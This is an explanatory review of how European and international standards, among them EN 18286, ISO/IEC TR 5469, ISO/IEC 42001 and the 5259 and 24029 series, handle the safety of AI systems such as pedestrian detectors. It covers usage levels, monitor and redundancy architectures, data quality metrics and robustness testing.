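CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents EN 18286:2026 as the first published standard supporting the AI Act. The standard sets requirements for the quality management system of any organisation that provides AI systems, in any sector, and gives guidance on meeting them. A quality management system is the set of procedures and responsibilities a company uses to control its work. At the maker of the lift-door detector, it would determine who approves new training pictures, how engineers test a retrained network before release, and what happens when a customer reports that a door has closed on someone. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the standard also addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity.

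The European Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on AI management, unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act, which covers quality management. The Act and the standard have different aims and concepts of risk. In the Act, as in IEC 61508, risk refers only to harm, while ISO/IEC 42001 uses a broader concept. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 may have many of the right procedures in place, but the certificate gives it no presumption of conformity with the Act.

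According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October.

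The legal effect of the citation is less clear. Under Article 40(1) of the AI Act, following a cited standard gives a presumption of conformity with Section 2 of Chapter III, which contains the technical requirements for high-risk systems, from risk management to cybersecurity. EN 18286 was written to support Article 17, on quality management, but that article is in Section 3, on the duties of providers. Read literally, Article 40(1) therefore gives no presumption of conformity with Article 17. The European Commission's 2025 request to the standards bodies also describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15.

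The Commission has nevertheless acted as if a standard could give a presumption of conformity with Article 17. It requested a standard on quality management and assessed whether ISO/IEC 42001 could give that presumption. The July 2026 amendment supports this reading, since one of its recitals refers to standards that give a presumption for the Act's "requirements or obligations". But a recital can only help to interpret an article, not extend it, and the EU's Court of Justice would ultimately decide the question. A cautious provider would treat EN 18286 as good evidence of compliance with Article 17 and keep its own record of how it meets each paragraph.

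The problem may disappear for machinery. Once the Commission writes the content of Article 17 into the Machinery Regulation's essential requirements, that regulation's own presumption of conformity can cover it.

EN 18286 also fits awkwardly with the Commission's checklist, which calls for requirements on products rather than companies. A quality management standard has to set requirements for the company because Article 17 does. The first standard cited under the Act therefore does not specify how often a detector may miss a person. That is left to the standards on technical requirements, which are at an earlier stage of development.

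### The remaining drafts

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228 ("pr" marks a draft), went to the national bodies for enquiry in May 2026. It is the standard closest to traditional safety engineering, since Article 9 of the Act requires providers to identify risks, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), or prEN 18229-1, covers logging, the automatic recording of events while a system operates. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) covers cybersecurity. The Slovenian editions of these last two drafts are dated July 2026. JTC 21 is also working on a standard for conformity assessment.

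EN 18286 reached the Official Journal almost a year after its enquiry began at the end of October 2025. If the drafts on risk management, logging and cybersecurity move at the same pace, the Commission could cite them by the middle of 2027. Providers of Annex III systems would then have about six months to apply them before December 2027, and makers of medical devices just over a year before August 2028. This is a rough estimate, and it may be optimistic because EN 18286 covers quality management, a mature subject with many existing standards to copy from, while there is far less agreement on how to test a neural network.

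Products would need further standards even if the set of general ones were complete. The July 2026 amendment calls on the Commission to request standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of the product laws, so that manufacturers don't have to test and document the same thing twice. Committees can finish these only after the Commission has cited the general standards they will build on.

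### Should private committees decide?

The argument for relying on standards is largely practical. Parliaments have neither the expertise to specify a test for a neural network nor the time to revise it whenever the technology changes. Companies will have to apply the tests, and their engineers know which ones are feasible. The European Commission adds that public authorities keep control because they first write the legal requirements and later decide whether to cite the standard.

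Critics reply that some of the questions are not technical. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* noted that CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations, would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights. Safety involves similar choices, such as how often a lift-door detector may miss a child's hand and whether it may perform worse for people in wheelchairs. The Commission can reject a standard that falls short of the Act, but the Act contains no error rate for comparison, and the Commission accepts that it may not interfere in a standard's technical content. The decision therefore falls to the private experts on the standards committee or, if they set no limit, to each manufacturer alone.

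The inquiry followed a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group argued that a few large technology companies dominate the work on AI standards, and it wanted the EU to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings. The European Commission holds no official statistics of its own and answered with a survey by JTC 21. In that survey, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence against the complaint, because an "independent" expert may be a consultant with industrial clients, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person.

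There is better evidence that other interests are represented in the work. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. These three and the environmental coalition ECOS receive about €4.2 million a year from the EU for their standards work on all subjects. They still find it hard to keep up with long procedures and to fund their participation, and ECOS mostly just monitors the AI work.

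Two rulings by the Court of Justice have strengthened the case for openness. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law and stressed the Commission's duty to monitor how such standards are made. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards. The Commission concludes that it must disclose any standard it has cited, which now includes EN 18286. It maintains that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. On this view, the public can comment during the enquiry but has no right to read a standard until the experts have settled it.

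The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and was satisfied that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, according to her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She also urged the Commission to press the standards bodies to work more openly and suggested several ways to do so.

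## How does functional safety engineering admit AI?

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024, is the main attempt to connect AI with the methods of IEC 61508. It covers three uses of AI. A neural network can form part of a safety function, for example by determining that a car must brake. AI can also control equipment while a conventional safety function protects against its errors. Or engineers can use AI as a tool to build a safety function that contains no AI.

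Under IEC 61508, engineers reduce risk in three steps: they design the hazard out, then add guards and protective devices, then inform the user. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers only the second step, so it has no method for AI that makes a product inherently safer or writes its warnings.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 classifies AI by two criteria. One is the usage level, which depends on how closely the AI is involved in a safety function. The table lists the six levels, with examples from a car.

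| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where it can make automated decisions | A network triggers the emergency brake |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but makes no automated decisions about its function | A network diagnoses a dirty camera lens |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A language model writes code for the emergency brake |
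| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A language model writes code for a dashboard warning |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network slows the car near schools, so the emergency brake acts less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A voice assistant runs on a separate computer |

The technology class depends on how far known methods can assure the AI. Existing functional safety standards are enough for Class I. They cover only part of what Class II needs, but developers can identify additional methods for the rest. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk sufficiently.

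One product usually contains components from more than one class. The library that does a network's arithmetic is ordinary C++ and belongs in Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III. A learned model can still reach Class I if it is simple enough for engineers to analyse and verify its parameters. Engineers can also extract a rule from the model and program it conventionally.

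| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A1 to C | Apply existing standards | Apply existing concepts plus additional requirements suited to the usage level | No adequate methods known in 2024 |
| Level D | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards |

At Levels A1 to C, the AI may learn only before release. Level D also permits learning in service, because nothing the AI learns at that level can affect the safety function.

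In TR 5469's combined table, all five Class II entries from A1 to C read "appropriate set of requirements", and the developer has to assemble that set from later chapters. The table also omits the safety integrity level (SIL). The SIL still applies, but TR 5469 doesn't specify how much more evidence a Class II network needs at SIL 3 than at SIL 1.

The boundary between Class II and Class III is also imprecise. TR 5469 puts its two worked examples, a car's camera network and a warehouse robot's depth-sensing network, in Class II because methods are available for each desired property. For specifying the car's training data, it lists "manual curation" and "active learning" (letting the model help choose which data to label). Both methods are sensible, but the example gives no evidence that they reduce risk by the amount any SIL requires. A developer who puts a network in Class II therefore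 still has to show that the available methods reduce risk enough.

For Class I elements, an annex comments on each entry in the technique lists in Part 3 of IEC 61508. Most techniques carry over to the supporting software. Coding standards, for example, work for the libraries but are very difficult to apply to the trained model. Other techniques need a new measure. A limit on the number of lines in a module means little for a neural network, so the annex proposes limiting the number of nodes, connections or layers instead.

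### From properties to acceptance criteria

For AI that existing standards do not fully cover, TR 5469 offers a "three-stage realisation principle". The stages are acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and from human experts (the stage that includes training), and processing new inputs to produce outputs. They are meant to bring data into a safety analysis that would otherwise cover mainly code, and they are not a development life cycle.

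At each stage, the developer chooses desirable properties, breaks them down into topics, finds methods for each topic and derives acceptance criteria. The developer must then make an overall argument, for instance an assurance case, that meeting these criteria also satisfies a general test of tolerable risk, such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable.

The car example has seven properties:

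- **Specifiability:** how to specify what a pedestrian looks like in a picture.
- **Interpretability:** how engineers can gain insight into the design.
- **Generalisation:** whether the network handles inputs that lie between its training examples.
- **Domain shift:** whether the car is still in the conditions that the training data represent.
- **Robustness:** whether a small disturbance can change the output.
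- **Diversity:** what makes two networks different enough to back each other up.
- **Confidence:** how to use the network's confidence scores.

The robot example adds others, including verifiability, which concerns how to measure performance and when to stop testing. Developers choose the list case by case, considering factors such as the degree of automation, the complexity of the environment and the maturity of the technology.

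For example, specifiability during training raises the topic of labelling. The developer has to decide how annotators should mark a half-hidden person and how many annotators should see each picture. One possible criterion is that two people label every image independently and a third relabels a random 10 per cent. An assessor can check that this happened, but TR 5469 sets no limit on the share of wrong labels, so the developer must justify one.

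Data coverage raises a similar problem. Suppose a developer describes street scenes by ten attributes, such as weather, lighting and clothing, with four possible values each. That gives 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations, too many to collect. TR 5469 borrows a technique from software testing, pairwise coverage, which requires every pair of values to appear somewhere in the data. There are only 45 × 16 = 720 such pairs. A data set could meet this requirement with rain at night, wheelchairs at night and wheelchairs in rain, but no wheelchair on a rainy night. For more serious risks, the developer can require every combination of three values, of which there are 7,680.

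### Architectures that contain a network's mistakes

TR 5469 favors a design that tolerates the network's failures over one that relies only on improving the network. It describes three failure-tolerant architectures, which a developer can combine.

In the backup architecture, a monitor watches the network and switches to a simpler conventional controller, or to a fail-safe action such as cutting the power, when it detects a problem. The monitor may check whether the input resembles the training data, whether the output is plausible, or whether the network's internal activity looks unusual. Its main weakness is that networks often give wrong answers with high confidence, so it may not detect that the network has missed a pedestrian. The backup action must also be safe. A warehouse robot can usually stop, but a car on a motorway cannot safely switch itself off, and an emergency brake is dangerous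 if it fails to act when needed.

The supervisor architecture, sometimes called a safety cage, does not depend on noticing that the network is wrong. A conventional function calculates which outputs are safe and blocks the rest. Fixed limits rarely work for a machine with momentum, because it can reach a state from which no command prevents an accident. The supervisor has to act while a safe state is still within reach. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, a simple version of this condition is

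*d* ≥ *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

where *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *v* the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act and *a* the deceleration. At 50 km/h, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the car needs about 15 metres. Control engineers use mathematical tools called barrier functions to derive such conditions for more complicated systems. If the limits are too tight, the network's behaviour ends up copying the limiter, and there is no longer any benefit in using AI.

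The redundancy architecture runs several models and combines their outputs, for example by majority vote. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), which presented the draft of TR 5469 at an ISO/IEC workshop, reserved redundancy for cases where neither a backup nor safe limits were known. The published TR 5469 drops this condition and treats any one of the three architectures as sufficient. The earlier condition was safer, because a vote protects against errors only when the models make different ones.

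A person can also act as supervisor, though TR 5469 warns that this may add risk. In its example, a driver who has not noticed black ice takes over from an automated car because it seems to be driving too cautiously.

### When redundant models err together

Suppose that three detectors each miss one pedestrian in 100, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect the person. If their errors are independent, the probability that two or more miss is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 3 in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each detector's misses come from scenes in which all three miss the person, such as when someone in dark clothing stands against a dark wall. The probability rises to about 12 in 10,000. Adding detectors that miss people in the same scenes can't bring it below 10 in 10,000, which is the rate of shared misses.

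Different neural networks can share blind spots for several reasons. Developers often train them on the same pictures, with the same labelling rules and gaps. TR 5469 notes that adversarial examples, inputs altered to mislead a network, generally also work on networks with other architectures. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues that found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The study covered language models rather than pedestrian detectors, but it is evidence against assuming that networks from different suppliers make independent errors.

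TR 5469 recommends diversity as a remedy: different teams, labelling rules, training data, problem formulations, hardware, sensors and types of AI. These are unlikely to be equally effective. For example, a second camera network built by another team still receives a dark image at night, whereas radar does not depend on light. TR 5469 also suggests using simulation to demonstrate that redundant networks have no common-cause failures (failures with a single shared cause). Simulation can find shared errors, but it can rule them out only in the scenes simulated. According to the IEC's list of changes, the third edition of IEC 61508 will add requirements on common-cause failures to Part 2.

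### The pedestrian detector, alone and guarded

If the network alone decides when the car performs an emergency stop, it is at Level A1. The libraries and the compiler are Class I, and the network is Class II if the developer can support that claim. TR 5469 also rates the camera network in its car example A1 and Class II. The developer would apply the IEC 61508 lists to the code, work through the three stages for the network and add at least one of the protective architectures. The complete function must still meet its SIL, and the network must not learn while the car is on the road.

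Developers could add a conventional distance monitor, made up of a radar and a programmed rule that brakes whenever the distance to an object in the car's path falls to the stopping distance calculated above. The monitor then becomes the safety function and has to meet the SIL. The detector only slows the car earlier, when it recognises a person further ahead. It moves to Level C because it is no longer part of the safety function but still affects how often the monitor has to act. TR 5469 mentions this kind of redesign as an option when developers cannot establish the right answers needed to test a model.

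The lower level depends on three conditions. First, the monitor must reduce the risk sufficiently by itself, because Level C is for AI whose failure is not critical to keeping risk acceptable. If a person steps out from behind a van 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the monitor will brake at once, but with the figures above the car will still hit the person at about 32 km/h. A detector that had noticed the person on the pavement could have slowed the car beforehand. If the manufacturer relies on that earlier braking to make the risk tolerable, the detector returns to Level A1.

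The monitor also does not protect against false alarms, so the design needs a second conventional limit, such as a cap on how hard the detector may brake. The monitor must be independent of the detector, because one fault can disable both if they share a computer or power supply.

Even with the monitor in place and these conditions met, at Level C a Class II detector must meet additional requirements, and the table lists no way to accept a Class III detector. Neither restriction applies at Level D, but the detector would qualify for that level only if it had no influence on the safety function, for example if it only counted pedestrians for a city's traffic planners.

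Deciding between Levels C and D can be difficult. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applies TR 5469 to refuelling ships with compressed hydrogen. Its AI system estimates the size of a leak and forecasts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. An independent conventional system shuts down the refuelling if the gas reaches a flammable concentration. The paper places the AI at Level D because it is separate from the shutdown system.

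The AI is separate from the shutdown system, but its forecast is meant to help operators avoid a shutdown, so it changes how often the shutdown system has to act. TR 5469 gives this effect as its example of Level C. At that level, the learned models could not learn in service, and they would have to meet additional requirements if they were Class II. The AI and the shutdown system can also use the same hydrogen sensors, so a faulty sensor could mislead the operators and prevent the shutdown at the same time.

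### AI that writes or checks safety software

Levels B1 and B2 cover AI that engineers use during development. An error by such a tool can still cause an accident, because a code generator can insert a fault and a testing tool can miss one. IEC 61508 makes a similar distinction for conventional tools, with class T2 for tools that can fail to reveal a defect and T3 for tools whose output can end up in the running software.

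Engineers deal with this risk through tool qualification, which means collecting evidence that a tool is reliable enough for its task. Tan explains that in aviation, the standard DO-330 sets the required rigour according to what the tool could affect and how critical the resulting software is. For simulators used to test AI, TR 5469 lists four things to assess: whether the tool suits the purpose, whether it can reveal faults, whether its models and code are correct, and how closely its results match reality. It notes that certified tools are hard to find for machine learning, because developers usually train networks with general-purpose software. The software that converts a trained network into the form that runs is easier to certify.

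A language model is much harder to qualify than a compiler because it may give different answers to the same request, and its supplier may replace it every few months. TR 5469 offers little help, since its draft was nearly complete when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its two worked examples are both about perception. Read literally, the table also rules out a Class III language model as a development tool, even if engineers check every line it writes.

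The alternative to qualifying the model is to check its output. Tan tested this approach on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. The plan divided the work into 17 units and fixed in advance, for each one, whether AI would take part and what evidence would be needed to accept the result. An AI-written program that generated the wing part's geometry passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. Some of the calculated stresses also looked favourable, but the required evidence of numerical stability was missing, so the procedure sent those results to an engineer instead of passing them. This was a single run that Tan designed and led, so it shows that the procedure can work but not how often it would catch a bad program.

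An automatic checker compares a program with a formal specification, but the specification may be wrong. A proof that the brake controller responds within 100 milliseconds does not show that 100 milliseconds is fast enough. Where no formal specification exists, a developer can estimate the error rate from samples. If *n* independent outputs contain no errors, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence, so a developer needs 3,000 correct outputs to show a rate below one in 1,000. The result applies only to the version of the model and the kind of task sampled. A second model's review of the code is weaker evidence, because the two models may make the same errors, and human reviewers tend to trust automated results too readily.

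### From a report to requirements

ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, began as one document meant to contain both requirements and guidance. According to the ISO/IEC project record, the committee closed this version on 6 May 2024 and registered Part 1 as a separate project the same day. Part 1 now contains the requirements, Part 2 the guidance and Part 3 examples.

Part 1 will set requirements, whereas TR 5469 only gives advice. Under TR 5469, a developer who trains three "redundant" networks on the same data has only disregarded that advice. If Part 1 requires diversity, an assessor can record the same choice as a failure to conform, and a customer can write the requirement into a contract. Part 1 also has to set the appropriate requirements for Class II at each usage level, which the table leaves open.

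The DIN entry for Part 1 shows that the series keeps the three uses of AI but extends the last one to cover verifying safety functions as well as designing and developing them. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for Part 2 adds that the guidance will cover all types of AI, with specific detail on machine learning, and will consider how security threats can affect safety.

The draft third edition of IEC 61508 uses the same technology classes and relies on TS 22440 for Class II. In BSI's entry for the draft, the scope of Part 1 does not mention Class III, which suggests that such AI will remain outside the standard. The draft of Part 3, on software, lists Class III, but BSI's summary of that clause is too garbled to show whether the committee intends to admit it.

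The third edition is nearly finished, but Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft in October 2026. The delay may not be purely procedural. A conference talk abstract published by exida, a functional safety consultancy, says the work is taking longer than expected and questions whether the proposed methods are adequate or whether crucial ones are still undiscovered. If the methods are inadequate, Part 1 could turn good practice into requirements without showing that a network that meets them is safe enough.

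In the meantime, developers can use the 2024 guide from the IET, which complements IEC 61508. It organises the safety argument around ten "pillars of assurance" rather than classes or levels. The pillars are hazard analysis, specification and architecture, data, machine learning, verification and validation, security, algorithmic behaviour, human factors, maintenance, and legal and ethical considerations. Developers have to consider how the pillars affect one another, since new training data, for example, can invalidate earlier tests. The guide also recommends version control of data, learning algorithms and third-party code as well as the finished software. According to the guide, many of the techniques in conventional standards cannot be applied to AI, so developers should justify their alternatives against the principles behind those standards.

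## What do the general AI standards contribute to safety?

ISO/IEC TR 5469 and the IET guide call for suitable data, robust networks and controlled development, but leave many of the detailed methods to other documents. Several of these are SC 42's general AI standards, which apply equally to film recommenders and pedestrian detectors. None of them limits how often a system may fail dangerously, but a safety engineer can still get some evidence from each, depending on what it covers.

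| Subject | Document | Main requirement or method | Evidence for a safety engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | ISO/IEC 42001 | Run a management system for AI, with policies, assigned roles, audits and corrective action | Records of who approved a change and how the company dealt with reported faults |
| Risk | ISO/IEC 23894 | Adapt the general risk process of ISO 31000 to AI (guidance only) | Typical AI risk sources, as prompts for a hazard analysis |
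| Risk | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Govern, map, measure and manage AI risks (voluntary) | A description of the context of use and records of tests |
| Life cycle | ISO/IEC 5338 | Follow defined processes for building and running an AI system | A plan that shows when each piece of evidence is due |
| Data quality | ISO/IEC 5259 series | Choose measures, set acceptance criteria and report the results | A data quality report |
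| Product quality | ISO/IEC 25059 | Describe an AI system by a standard list of quality characteristics | A checklist for finding missing requirements |
| Robustness | ISO/IEC 24029 series | Test neural networks with formal and statistical methods | A proof, a counterexample or a measured drop in performance |

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2023) requires a company's top management to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities and provide resources. The company must decide which AI risks are acceptable, assess and treat its risks, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An annex lists controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk. The company chooses the controls it needs and explains in a "statement of applicability" why it included or omitted each one.

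An auditor could check that the maker of the pedestrian detector has criteria for releasing a retrained network, that a manager applied them and that engineers investigated reported failures. The auditor would not have to test the detector. Each company sets its own risk criteria, so a company that accepts a detector that misses one pedestrian in 100 could hold the same certificate as one that allows only one miss in 10,000. A company also decides which parts of its organization the management system covers, so a customer should check that the certificate includes the department that develops the detector.

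The standard's focus on the organisation is deliberate. Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* describes the standard as a way to manage AI risks across an organisation rather than to examine specific applications. ISO makes a similarly modest claim in the text, that a conforming organisation can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability.

Promoters of ISO/IEC 42001 argue that it makes a company more trustworthy. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* presents the standard as a way to reassure stakeholders that a company develops its systems responsibly. ISO's catalogue entry (2023) lists traceability, reliability and lower costs among the standard's benefits. Both organisations have a commercial interest, since BSI sells certification and ISO sells the text.

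A better argument for certification is that machine learning products change. A detector that was safe at launch can become unsafe through data drift or careless retraining, and a company without the right procedures may not notice. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, expects an AI management system to include continuous performance review and to involve developers, compliance teams and risk specialists in decisions. IEC 61508 also relies on disciplined work to control systematic faults. A management system certificate is therefore useful supporting evidence, but it does not solve the problems of specification and testing that Adelard also identifies.

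CEN adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a European standard in March 2026, but it is not a substitute for EN 18286 under the AI Act.

### Two meanings of risk

ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 follow ISO 31000 in defining risk broadly as the effect of uncertainty, whether good or bad. In functional safety, risk covers only the probability and severity of harm. The NIST framework falls between the two, because it combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences but includes good consequences as well as bad ones. In a note to ISO/IEC 42001, ISO acknowledges that the definition of risk varies between sectors.

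Both meanings are legitimate. A carmaker has to think about late deliveries, fines and lost sales as well as injuries. The trouble starts when it puts them all on one scale. Many companies score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for consequence, then multiply the two numbers. A register for the braking system might contain these entries (the scores are invented):

| Event | Likelihood | Consequence | Score |
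|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers complain about false alarms | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| The car fails to brake for a wheelchair user at night | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The company would deal with the complaints first. The cheapest remedy is to raise the detection threshold, which makes the system miss pedestrians more often. The register might not show the change, because misses can become ten times as frequent and still be rare enough to score 1 for likelihood. In a functional safety analysis, the engineers would compare the rate of dangerous misses with a tolerable rate, and no commercial benefit could justify exceeding it. They would assess the physical danger of false alarms separately from the complaints.

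The two meanings also lead to different remedies. Under ISO 31000, an organisation can share a risk by buying insurance, or take on more risk to pursue an opportunity. Insurance reduces the carmaker's financial risk but not the pedestrian's risk of injury. In ISO/IEC 42001, a control can be a policy or a practice, and ISO warns that controls may not always have the intended effect. An entry marked "controlled" might therefore refer to a written instruction, while a safety engineer might take it to mean a braking function with a SIL.

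General AI standards and safety engineering also differ on who decides what risk is acceptable. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set its own risk criteria and refers to other standards for advice on how much risk it is "willing to pursue or retain". In safety engineering, the limit reflects what society tolerates, because the people at risk did not choose the organisation's objectives.

ISO/IEC 42001 partly makes up for this by requiring a separate assessment of how an AI system affects individuals, groups and society. A company can also keep its hazards in a separate log and treat the tolerable rate as a fixed limit on its business decisions. ISO/IEC 23894 and the NIST framework are still useful under that arrangement. For example, ISO/IEC 23894 lists the complexity of the environment and the level of automation as sources of risk, which engineers can use as prompts when looking for hazards.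 But neither document sets a tolerable level of harm.

### Life cycle and product quality

ISO/IEC 5338 extends the general standards for system and software life cycles with processes specific to AI, such as data preparation and continuous validation. It helps a developer plan when to collect evidence. For example, before engineers see the test results, they should decide how much performance the detector may lose in rain. Otherwise, they may be tempted to choose a limit it already meets. IEC 61508 has its own life cycle, which begins with hazards, so the developer has to combine the two.

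ISO/IEC 25059 extends an existing family of software quality standards to AI. Its quality model treats robustness as part of reliability, and the share of correct outputs as part of "functional correctness". It also covers people's ability to control the system and intervene, as well as transparency, which IEEE 7001 covers in more detail. An engineer could use the model as a checklist to find missing requirements, such as how a driver can override automatic braking. However, the model does not rank errors by danger. A missed pedestrian and a false alarm both reduce functional correctness, although they create different hazards.

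### Data quality

The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality in several documents. Part 2 defines measures, and Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality but, according to ISO (2024), does not define detailed methods or metrics. The final draft of Part 2 lists 23 characteristics of data (ISO, 2024). Nine of them, including balance, diversity and representativeness, go beyond an older general standard. The developer selects the relevant characteristics, sets acceptance criteria for the intended use and reports whether the data meet them.

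Most of the measures are simple ratios. Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, express them as

*X* = *A*/*B* = (1/|*U*|) Σ *φ*(*u*)

where *U* is the set of items to count, |*U*| is their number, and *φ*(*u*) is 1 if item *u* meets the requirement and 0 if it does not (partial scores are possible). For record completeness, the items are the rows of a table, and a row meets the requirement if it has no missing values. If a developer has 200,000 pictures, each with a row for its time, place, weather and labels, and 190,000 of the rows are complete, then *X* = 0.95. The data could score a perfect 1 without containing a single wheelchair.

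For other measures, the standards give formulas but leave out details needed to calculate them. Syntactic accuracy, for example, is the share of values that have a valid form, but the standards do not explain how to decide whether a value is valid. Jung and colleagues filled such gaps for 20 measures by having software learn the rules from clean data. When they corrupted half the values in the affected columns of a small table of hospital data, typing errors lowered the syntactic accuracy score by 0.49. Swapping values within a column lowered it by only 0.004, because the swapped values still had a valid form. The same check would miss a label changed from "pedestrian" to "cyclist" in the detector's training data.

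Semantic accuracy, the share of values that are true, fell by 0.57 after the swaps, but a language model had to judge each value. Another measure improved as the data got worse, because typing errors create unique values, which raise its score. These experiments used a table rather than pictures, but they show that a high score can be misleading unless someone has checked that the measure responds to the relevant errors.

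Some measures designed for images are easy to automate, including the balance of brightness and of the boxes around objects. The brightness measure could show that a data set has few dark scenes. But Jung and colleagues conclude that software cannot calculate the representativeness ratio without an expert's judgement. This is a serious gap for safety. It is also a serious gap for compliance, because Article 10 of the AI Act requires data to be "sufficiently representative".

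*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) proposes a numerical test for aircraft. The test divides the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to work, into parts and checks that each part has enough data. It then compares the distribution of the data with a target distribution, using two measures of difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and Cramér's *V*.

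The paper rejects the more familiar chi-squared test because it becomes unusable on very large data sets. If 30 per cent of driving takes place at night and 31 per cent of the pictures show night scenes, the test statistic is about 0.5 for 1,000 pictures, well below the usual limit of 3.8. For a million pictures it is about 480, so the data fail even though the mismatch is just as trivial. Cramér's *V* is about 0.02 in both cases. The method still depends on an assumed target distribution and does not yet check whether the data cover combinations of conditions.

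Even data that match the traffic may be unsuitable for safety. If one scene in 100,000 shows a wheelchair at night, a representative set of 100,000 pictures will contain about one. The practitioners interviewed for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) therefore understood representativeness as coverage of the situations in which a system must behave safely. One, who works with crash data from vehicle fleets, pointed out that the most severe crashes destroy the recording equipment; the resulting data set can be complete and accurate by every ratio and still lack the most important cases.

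### Robustness of neural networks

The ISO/IEC 24029 series examines whether a network keeps working when its inputs change. Part 2 covers formal methods, which use mathematics to prove a property for every input in a defined set. One such property is stability, which ISO (2023) defines for a classifier as giving the same decision throughout the set. For a picture *x*⁰ in which the detector correctly finds a pedestrian, a developer could write it as

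*s*(*x*) > *z* for every *x* such that |*xᵢ* − *x*⁰*ᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for all pixels *i*

where *s* is the detector's score, *z* the braking threshold and *ε* the largest change allowed in any pixel. Even for a small picture, there are far too many such changes to test one by one.

A very simple detector, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, shows how a proof can work. The worst possible change lowers the score by *ε* times the sum of the absolute weights. If the score is 4, the threshold is 3 and the absolute weights add up to 50, then with *ε* = 0.01 the score cannot fall below 3.5, so stability holds. With *ε* = 0.03, it can fall to 2.5, and the calculation gives a picture that the detector would miss.

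Real networks have many layers, so tools either search for the exact worst case, which can take too long, or calculate a cautious lower bound. If the bound is 2.8, the true minimum might be above or below 3, so the result is inconclusive. Proofs are especially difficult for transformers, the type of network used in most language models.

A proof of this kind is strong evidence, but only about small pixel changes to one test picture. It does not cover other pictures or larger changes, such as a person opening an umbrella. ISO also describes global properties, which hold for all possible inputs. These are easier to specify for an aircraft collision avoidance system, whose inputs have a clear meaning, than for a system that uses camera images.

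Part 2 covers three other properties. Sensitivity concerns how much the output varies. Relevance concerns which inputs influenced the output, for example whether a network recognised a vehicle by its wheels. Experts can disagree about which inputs did, and developers need the explanation methods that ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes. Reachability, the property closest to a hazard analysis, concerns whether a system under the network's control can enter a dangerous state, such as a collision between two aircraft. The result is reliable only if the model of the environment is accurate.

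Part 3 covers statistical methods, which can explore a wider range of conditions but cannot guarantee that no failure remains. A December 2025 draft (ISO, 2025) requires developers to document their test conditions, justify a threshold and set it before the assessment. One method compares performance in normal and altered conditions. If a detector finds 98 per cent of pedestrians in clear weather and 95 per cent in rain, the drop is 3 percentage points, and the detector passes if the threshold is 4. A detector that finds 80 per cent in both conditions has no drop, so it would count as more robust although it is far more dangerous. Safety engineers therefore need the miss rates as well as the difference between them.

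The draft also requires tests of meaningful combinations, such as rain at night, and regular checks with data from actual use. Developers should test again after moving the network to the car's computer, because lower numerical precision can change its outputs. Another method estimates the probability that a network violates a robustness property and compares it with a limit. The limit resembles a SIL target, but it applies to sampled changes in the input rather than hours of driving. To convert between the two, developers must know how often those changes occur on the road.

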